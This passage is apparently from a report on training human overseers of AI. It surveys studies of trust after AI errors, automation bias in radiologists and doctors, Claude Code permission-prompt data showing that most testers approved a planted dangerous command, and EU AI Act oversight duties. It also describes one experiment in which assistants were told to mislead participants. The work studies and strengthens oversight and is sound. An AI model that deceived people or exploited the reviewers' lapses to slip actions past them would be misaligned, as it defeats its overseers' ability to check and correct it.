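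The pairs would also have to match the kind of error overseers need to catch. Two conflicting answers about an effusion are an example of wrong advice, and might lead an overseer to check the model's answers. To prepare her for omissions, a trainer could use two full reports on the same X-ray, requested in different words, where only one mentions the effusion.

A trainer could make such a pair more like a real failure by showing the faulty report first, as if it were an ordinary case. The overseer would decide whether to accept it before seeing the other report and the expert's reading of the X-ray. If she accepted the faulty report, she would have made the mistake herself.

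## Experiments on trust after people see errors

Operators of the simulated spacecraft kept using an aid after it had failed, but checked it more. Other people who see a system make mistakes stop using it and rely on their own judgment, which is a bad choice if the system is more accurate. A lesson built on inconsistent pairs deliberately shows people mistakes, so a trainer needs to know which reaction to expect.

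### Giving up on a better forecaster

The best-known evidence that people abandon a system after seeing it err comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five studies in which people could bet on either a human's forecasts or a statistical model's. In the first study, 361 people played a university admissions officer. They used data on past business students, such as test scores and work experience, to forecast each student's percentile rank among classmates.

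One group watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Another group made 15 forecasts of their own, a third saw both kinds of forecast, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their pay for the next ten students would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. The pay was $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

People who had seen the model's results were much less likely to choose it. Judging from the published test statistics, the gap between people who had seen both kinds of forecast and people who had not seen the model's was roughly 40 percentage points. In a later online study, in which 1,036 people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, the gap was about 15 points. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both kinds of forecast saw the model do better. They were still less likely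 to choose it than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was statistically significant in three of four comparisons.

In the first study, the model's forecasts would have earned people an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own. Across the studies, relying on the human forecasts cost people 22% to 40% of the bonus.

People judged the model's mistakes more harshly than human ones. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged about 3.1 out of 5 among people who had not seen its forecasts and about 2.6 among those who had. Seeing human forecasts did not consistently lower confidence in the human forecasters, even though they made larger errors. The pattern was the same when the human forecaster was a stranger, so people were not just defending their own work.

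The participants had some reason to be unimpressed. The model earned an average of $1.78 at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles, so only about 18% of its forecasts were that close. Someone who watched it make 15 forecasts would have seen about 12 misses. An overseer would have far less reason to be disappointed in a model that is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions.

People in these studies also had to choose one forecaster for all ten students, so their choices don't show whether they distrusted every forecast or would have kept the good ones and rejected the bad ones. An overseer decides output by output, so she can lose confidence in a model and still accept most of what it produces.

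Overseers may be less prone to this reaction, since correcting outputs is part of their job. A follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), reported three more studies in which people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly.

### A preference for algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found what looks like the opposite. Their participants made an estimate, received advice and then revised the estimate. The researchers measured how far people moved toward the advice:

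weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Everyone doing a task got the same advice, but some people read that it came from an algorithm and others read that it came from people. If someone guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, is given the advice "163" and changes her answer to 153, she has given the advice a weight of 50%, because she moved halfway toward it.

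| Task | Weight on advice from "people" | Weight on advice from an "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 30% | 45% |
| Forecast a song's chart position | 21% | 37% |
| Predict romantic attraction | 26% | 38% |

Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the attraction result. On average, these researchers expected people to give human advice 14 points more weight than an algorithm's, but people gave it about 11 points less.

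The two sets of results are compatible because nobody in these three tasks saw the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that in the 2015 studies, people who had not seen the model perform also chose it more often than they chose the human. So people tend to favour an algorithm at first and turn against it after they see it make a mistake.

The studies also differed in what people compared the algorithm with. Logg and colleagues used other people's advice, while most of the 2015 studies used the participant's own forecast. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without a practice stage, people's preference for the algorithm was weaker if the alternative was their own estimate. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore overconfidence in one's own judgment. This could matter for overseers, who are often experts. In another experiment by Logg and colleagues,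 professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

Seeing a system make errors does not always put people off it. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people continued to prefer the arguments of an "expert system" after they had seen it err.

In 2003, Mary Dzindolet and colleagues reported experiments in which people looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with help from an automated aid. People trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err raised their trust and reliance again, even when this was unwarranted.

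A trainer who plans to explain each inconsistent pair faces a problem, because the explanation might just reassure overseers that the errors are understandable instead of helping them recognise the next one.

### Five confident mistakes

Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to study how long a few errors affect people. In each of 60 rounds, participants saw a question, a simulated AI system's answer and the system's stated confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the result. The questions had fictional premises, so participants couldn't know or look up the answers, and the stated confidence was their main clue.

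In normal rounds the system was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence was between 45% and 85% when it was right and between 20% and 55% when it was wrong, so people could learn to use it to judge the answers. One group saw only normal rounds. Another saw ten normal rounds, then five wrong answers with a stated confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 more normal rounds.

After the five confident errors, the average bet dropped by 1.4 cents, and it did not recover. The researchers also varied the number of errors:

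| Confidently wrong answers | Average bet, up to round 40 | Average bet, after round 40 | Correct judgments, up to round 40 | Correct judgments, after round 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% |

In the last 20 rounds, people who had seen five confident errors were again judging the answers almost as well as people who had seen none (90% compared with 92%), but they were still less confident, betting 1.5 cents less. After nine errors, people's judgment also improved, from 72% to 84%, but their bets barely rose.

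People bet on their own judgment of whether the system's answer was right, so someone who was certain it was wrong could bet the full 10 cents. This means the bet is not quite a measure of trust in the system, although Dhuliawala and colleagues treat it as one. A low bet shows that a person was unsure whether the system was right, which is different from rejecting its answer. In a hospital, an overseer who is similarly unsure might ask for more second opinions without overriding more findings.

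The system could also mislead people by giving correct answers with very low confidence. Five such answers lowered people's bets less than confident errors did, but lowered their earnings almost as much. People won 4.2 cents a round afterwards, compared with 4.0 after confident errors and 5.2 when they had seen neither.

"Long-term" in this experiment means within a session that lasted less than seven minutes on average. Dhuliawala and colleagues suggest that longer gaps between uses could dampen such reactions. The experiment doesn't show whether an overseer who sees five inconsistent pairs would trust the model less for an hour or for a month.

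### When nobody says who was right

People in the betting game and the forecasting studies learned the true answer each time, but overseers often don't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters in four experiments. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. The researchers had told the assistant which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it was always right, always wrong or, in some experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

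The third experiment, with 420 students, gives the clearest comparison because the researchers randomly chose who would learn the right answer after each conversation. The fifth and last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the assistant's advice on it was always wrong. Some participants talked with the assistant, and others got only a one-line hint that stated its answer. The table shows how many people gave up their right answer.

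| | Assistant right in the first four | Assistant wrong in the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people followed an assistant with a good record far more than one with a bad record. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier experiment without feedback gave 128 students questions they were unsure about. The assistant changed their minds roughly 90% of the time, whether it had been right in all, half or none of the earlier conversations.

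Every figure in the table, including the 67%, is a rate of overreliance, because the last piece of advice was always wrong. Feedback protected people from an assistant that was always wrong, but a run of confirmed successes left them vulnerable when a good assistant made an error.

The first experiment, with 123 students, offers some evidence on whether feedback taught people to recognise bad advice or only to follow less of it, because the last piece of advice was right for about half of them. After four wrong answers and feedback, people followed that last piece 61% of the time, compared with 95% after four right ones. But across all the groups, people followed false advice (82%) at least as often as true advice (76%). The researchers had expected a bad record to make people think harder and so become better at separating true claims from false ones. On one of their two measures, the change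 in people's confidence, the result was significantly in the opposite direction.

That is blanket distrust. It was a sensible response, because the assistant had been wrong all four times and nothing about its answers showed when it might be right.

Another puzzle in the experiments without feedback is that many people resisted the assistant's false arguments but were no more careful with it later. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the assistant changed people's minds 81% of the time when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. In the second experiment, people thought the assistant that was always right made fewer errors than the other two, but they followed all three equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the assistant is unreliable, unless someone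 confirms that it was wrong.

An inconsistent pair could provide part of that confirmation, since it proves that the model made an error. None of these experiments tested whether knowing this is enough to change people's behaviour. A trainer who has expert labels should probably still show them, since people in these experiments changed their behaviour only when they knew which answers were wrong.

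Trust in the assistant began high and had little room to grow. In the fourth experiment, where everyone got feedback, people who disagreed with GPT-5 in the first conversation gave in 83% of the time, compared with 50% for people who talked with a human advisor. By the last conversation, people followed the AI 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, which was not a significant difference. The human advisors often explained right answers badly, which may be why a good record did little for them. But the result also fits the idea that a poor record lowers people's trust in a machine more than in a person.

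These assistants were unusual because the researchers had instructed them to be persuasive and, when necessary, to mislead. The students earned nothing extra for accuracy, and each had only five short conversations. An overseer of a model that is right 80% of the time would see a much more mixed record and need more than four cases to learn from it.

### Warnings and expressions of doubt

Feedback takes a lot of resources to provide, so many products only warn their users. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of warning users in an experiment with 400 people. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then again after reading advice from GPT-4o. The advice on the logic questions was right about half the time.

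Some people saw plain advice. Others saw the same advice with a disclaimer reminding them to verify it. A third version highlighted words the model had generated with low confidence. The last version gave an argument for an answer without stating the answer, so people had to work it out.

The table covers the logic questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice. d′ and c are calculated from the published rates.

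| Version of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | d′ | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | +0.13 |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | +0.06 |

Highlighting significantly reduced overreliance, but people also seemed to follow less of the good advice. Most of its effect was on their criterion for accepting advice. Leaving the answer unstated had a similar drawback, and people spent longer on the advice. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio of good to bad advice followed (p = 0.04).

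These results do not show that a one-line reminder solves the problem. The researchers made many comparisons without correcting for their number, and the logic result rests on two questions. The disclaimer did not help with the jars. If we count people as following advice when they moved more than halfway toward it, they followed 80% of helpful advice and 61% of unhelpful advice without the disclaimer, and 74% and 53% with it. d′ was about 0.57 in both conditions, so the disclaimer made people more cautious but no better at telling helpful advice from unhelpful advice. When the advice left the final number unstated, people followed 45% of both kinds, so they could not tell the two apart.

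A disclaimer contains no information about which answers are wrong. If it helped with the logic questions, it probably did so by making people reread the argument, where a careful reader can find a flaw. Being careful doesn't help people count beans that are hidden behind other beans. This explanation agrees with the maze experiments, in which people caught more errors when checking was easy. Bo and colleagues add that users may learn to ignore a warning that never changes, as people do with alarms that go off too often, but four questions are too few to test for that.

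A model can also express doubt about a particular answer. In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a simulated AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and were more accurate, because they followed fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Such phrases can raise d′ only if the model expresses doubt more often when it is wrong. If it hedges at random, people will follow fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones.

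Bo and colleagues also found that people's confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had used the advice well. On the logic questions, confidence rose more when people had wrongly followed or ignored the advice than when they had made the right choice.

### When distrust spreads

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed that people who see a system's errors can learn to doubt some of its answers while continuing to accept the rest. Their 200 participants watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI system then said which colour had the most dots and how confident it was, and participants judged whether it was right. They did this 50 times and learned the result each time. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant.

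The system was right half the time. Some people saw confidence scores that matched how often it was right, while others saw scores that were too high or too low. A final group saw reversed scores, so high confidence meant the system was probably wrong.

| Confidence scores | Correct judgments, first 10 trials | Correct judgments, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
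| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

With fair scores, people's acceptance of right answers rose from 72% to 90%, and their acceptance of wrong ones fell from 48% to 18%. Their ability to tell the two apart (d′) rose from about 0.63 to 2.20. Their general suspicion (the criterion c) hardly changed, from −0.27 to −0.18, even though they saw about 25 errors. A trainer who shows overseers inconsistent pairs would want the same result.

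Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a simple equation. If *s* is the confidence that the system states and *p* is how likely a person thinks it is to be right, then:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b + w × log(s ÷ (1 − s))

The number *b* is the person's general trust, and *w* is how much weight she gives the stated confidence. After each answer, both change in proportion to how surprising the result was. For people whose system was overconfident, *b* fell from about 0.6 to about −1.9, and *w* rose from roughly 0.55 to about 2.8. At the start, they would have put the chance that an answer was right at about 65% when the stated confidence was 50%, and at about 86% when it was 90%. By the end, those estimates were about 13% and 99%, because they trusted the system less overall but trusted its most confident answers more.

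Learning was more limited with the reversed scores. In the last 20 trials, 44% of people in that group were still at or below 60% accuracy, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Everyone expected confidence to be a good sign, and these people barely changed that belief when the system turned out to be wrong. Overseers could have the same trouble learning any cue that contradicts what they already believe, for example that fluent, detailed answers are more likely to be wrong.

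The task was also far easier than real oversight. Every answer came with a score, and the scores were such a good cue that a perfect learner could have reached 97%. An overseer who has seen five inconsistent pairs has a weaker cue and a tenth as many examples.

Dhuliawala and colleagues came closer to the overseer's situation in another version of their betting game, where each question was labelled as trivia or mathematics. The system gave confidently wrong answers to only one type. Bets should fall equally on both types if people reacted with blanket distrust, but only on the affected type if they learned exactly where the system had failed.

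The result was in between. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other, and both drops were significant. More than half of the loss of confidence therefore spread to questions on which the system had given no reason for it, even though people could see each question's type and learned after every round whether the system had been right.

This matters for inconsistent pairs because a lesson would usually cover only a few types of input. If MedGemma 4B contradicts itself about fluid around the lungs, an overseer should become more careful with that question. On this evidence, she would probably also trust its answers about broken ribs less. Some of that is reasonable, because the same model produces both answers and a fault in one area makes a fault in another more likely. Whether she overreacts depends on how often the model is wrong about ribs, so an experimenter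 has to measure that too.

The spacecraft trainees reacted more narrowly, watching only for the kind of failure they had already seen. This may be because trainees could respond to their doubts by checking alarms against the tank readings more often, while players of the betting game had nothing to check and could only bet less. The aid's functions were also easier to tell apart than two kinds of answer from the same system.

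In Jones and colleagues' experiments, errors had no visible cue, and people who got feedback became warier of whatever the assistant said next. So distrust seems most likely to stay limited to the kind of answer that was wrong when people can see what the errors have in common, learn which answers were wrong, and can check the next one. A lesson made of pairs can provide the first two if the trainer chooses flips with a shared cue and adds expert labels, but whether people can check the next answer depends on the job.

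The two-type betting game would be a good basis for testing this. An experimenter could replace the confident errors with inconsistent pairs of one type, show them before the game starts, and label each pair for half the participants. She would also need to record how often people accept right and wrong answers of each type.

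## Studies of professionals who check AI at work

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers who risked little more than a small bonus. Radiologists have years of training and are responsible for what they report, so they might catch wrong advice that a volunteer would accept. Studies of clinicians partly support this. Experienced readers of scans resist wrong suggestions better than beginners do, but in one well-known experiment, even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the software was wrong.

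### Experience and wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, though the system was simulated. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct so that the system would seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

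The table gives the radiologists' accuracy as reported in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. The last column is a lower limit for d′, calculated as if every incorrect rating in the third column matched the wrong suggestion.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | d′, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
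| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | −0.02 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.21 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.81 |

Experience made almost no difference when the software's suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced. The experienced radiologists had learned nothing about this software's faults, so their advantage probably came from being better at reading mammograms. An inexperienced radiologist who learned to doubt the software would still have to read the image herself. The figures don't compare reading with and without the software, so they don't show how well she would do.

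Errors were also common in this test, where 30% of the last 40 suggestions were wrong. At that rate, the most experienced group would be about 71% accurate and the least experienced about 62%. If only 5% of suggestions were wrong and people behaved the same way, their accuracy would be about 80% and 77%. A hospital with good software could therefore see little difference in accuracy between its senior and junior staff until the software made a mistake.

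The ten correct suggestions at the start may have made the radiologists less careful. On the simulated spacecraft, one early failure had the opposite effect. An experimenter could repeat the mammography study, first showing half the radiologists some inconsistent pairs. According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggested other remedies: showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. In the experiments described earlier, explanations and accountability both had mixed results.

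In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers searched 20 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in artery walls, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers.

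Experience seems to have protected readers completely in that study, but each percentage comes from only 30 readings. The false marks may also have been easy for an expert to check. Two of the published examples are harmless variations in artery shape, which an experienced reader can recognise by looking at the marked spot.

When software misses something, it leaves no mark for the radiologist to check. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI failed to flag cancers, the share that the typical radiologist found fell from 71% to 39%. Radiologists also spent less time looking at those cases. A lesson about the software's errors would help here only if it changed where radiologists looked, because they can't apply what they learned to a spot they haven't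 examined.

Explaining an AI's suggestion can also mislead clinicians. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. When a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation, their choices became significantly less accurate.

### Doctors who had taken an AI course

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

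The doctors, all registered in Pakistan, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. Half the doctors got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. They gave credit for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

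| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The true loss in diagnostic accuracy is plausibly between 8 and 20 points, averaged over all six cases, including the three with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the loss was about twice as large on the other three, where the advice was wrong. Under that assumption, about 62% of first-choice diagnoses in those three cases were still right, so the doctors did not follow the model blindly.

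In the trial, bad advice still misled doctors who had taken 20 hours of general instruction. Both groups had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether it helped. Untrained doctors might have lost the same 14 points or twice as many. The trial also had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so it can't show how much good advice the doctors turned down or whether the course made them too suspicious.

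The trial is even further from a test of inconsistent pairs. A course on critical evaluation teaches doctors to check a model's output, but a lesson with good pairs would teach them which of that model's outputs most need checking. The researchers also wrote the errors, so a doctor who had studied how ChatGPT-4o contradicts itself would have learned about the model's own faults, which might have nothing in common with the planted ones. A fair test would use errors the model really makes. All the doctors could take the same course until the last hour, which one group would spend on inconsistent pairs and the other on ordinary practice cases from the same model.

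The same team has since tried a reminder during the task. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) is a trial with 72 AI-trained physicians. According to its registration on DecenTrialz, a website that lists clinical trials, the nudge combines a statement of the model's usual accuracy with a colour-coded confidence signal for each case. The statement should mainly change how cautious doctors are in general, while the signal could help them tell good advice from bad. Any benefit could come from either part.

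### Approvals and overrides in daily work

Trials are short, and the researchers decide how often the AI is wrong. Records of daily work cover far more decisions, but they usually show only whether people accepted an output, not whether they should have.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the programmer using it for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

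Most commands are harmless, so the 97% approval rate doesn't necessarily mean reviewers were careless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. The 39% is just as hard to interpret, since a user may reject a sound plan because she prefers a different approach.

Anthropic paid for a test of whether people catch dangerous commands, using 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one prompt. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Ordinary users refuse 3% of all commands. Refusing commands at random at that rate would catch 3% of the dangerous ones, so testers late in a session did little better than random refusal.

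One reason to be careful with these figures is that Anthropic published them to explain why an automatic check would replace most of the prompts, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose. People who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Still, a programmer can often check a command just by reading it, and most testers approved one that was plainly dangerous.

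In public agencies, a low override rate may reflect pressure from managers. The EDPS describes an algorithm that Poland's employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016 to 2019), many employees sent out automated debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

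A lesson about the algorithm's errors might have made an adviser much better at spotting wrong classifications, but her override rate would have stayed at zero if her manager prohibited overrides.

Comparable figures for hospitals are hard to find, and they would have a similar problem. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) reports why radiology residents changed their ratings after seeing an AI system's output. In some cases the AI had drawn their attention to something they had missed, and in others they trusted it more than their own judgment. No single reason dominated. A hospital's records would show both as a radiologist changing a rating to agree with the AI's output, although only in the first case does the radiologist look at the image again.

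Auditing every override doesn't show a hospital what share of the AI's errors its radiologists catch. Suppose radiologists override 300 of 10,000 outputs, and experts later find that 240 of those overrides were right. If 20 of the 9,700 accepted outputs were wrong, the radiologists caught 240 of 260 errors, or 92%. If 290 were wrong, they caught 240 of 530, or 45%. The override rate is 3% in both cases. To tell them apart, experts also have to check a random sample of the accepted outputs.

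### What European law requires in December 2026

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with what overseers should know. Only one of them applies so far.

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Companies that supply or use any AI system | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since July 2026 |
| 14 | Suppliers of high-risk systems | Systems that people can effectively oversee | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
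| 26(2) | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, set the later dates. The 2027 date covers uses such as hiring, and the 2028 date AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to that month's update of the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025).

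The July amendment also weakened the duty that already applies. Under the earlier wording of the European Commission's *Article 4*, companies had to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy". Now they must take measures to support the development of AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The European Union justified the change by saying that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened small ones.

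The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the oversight rule, which requires a supplier to enable overseers, as appropriate, to understand the system's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Article 26, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires training but does not specify its content.

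Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since a warning alone achieved little in the spacecraft experiments. In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the Act focuses on suppliers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also think a duty to raise awareness is difficult to enforce. It is easier for an inspector to check that a manual mentions automation bias than to check what an overseer has in mind when she accepts an output.

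Article 14 also omits the tendency to reject good outputs, although it requires that overseers be aware they may rely on a system too much. France's data protection authority, by contrast, warns that people may accept a system's suggestions blindly or reject them "on principle", and that both make decisions worse (CNIL, 2024).

The EU's data protection rules, an older law, already restrict decisions that a machine makes alone. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), cites official guidelines under which an employee who routinely applies a machine's output, without any real influence on the result, does not count as human involvement. An organisation's override rate would not by itself prove such influence, because staff could raise it by overriding outputs at random.

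### Official advice on training

Neither the AI Act's articles on oversight nor the most detailed official checklist recommends showing overseers inconsistent outputs. The checklist, EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), is a voluntary self-assessment tool for EU institutions and does not test legal compliance.

Some of the checklist's advice would fit lessons with inconsistent pairs. It recommends mandatory onboarding that covers a system's limits and possible failures, and exercises based on known failure cases. A pair with an expert's label is one such case. It also recommends reviewing the oversight procedure after each update, because a change in the system can make earlier training obsolete, including lessons with pairs.

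The checklist could also help an organisation find out whether such lessons work. Its suggestions are to test staff occasionally without the system's help, have auditors check a sample of past decisions (10%, for example), and regularly insert deliberate errors into the work to see who notices. Anthropic's test with the dangerous command was an example of the last. An organisation could give the lesson to half its overseers and compare their results with those of the other half.

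It would need carefully chosen measures, though. The EDPS gives error detection rate and override frequency as examples of ways to track oversight, but blanket distrust can raise both while making final decisions worse, as in the invented example of 100 outputs. The harm would show up only in a measure of how oversight affects the quality of decisions, which the checklist recommends separately.
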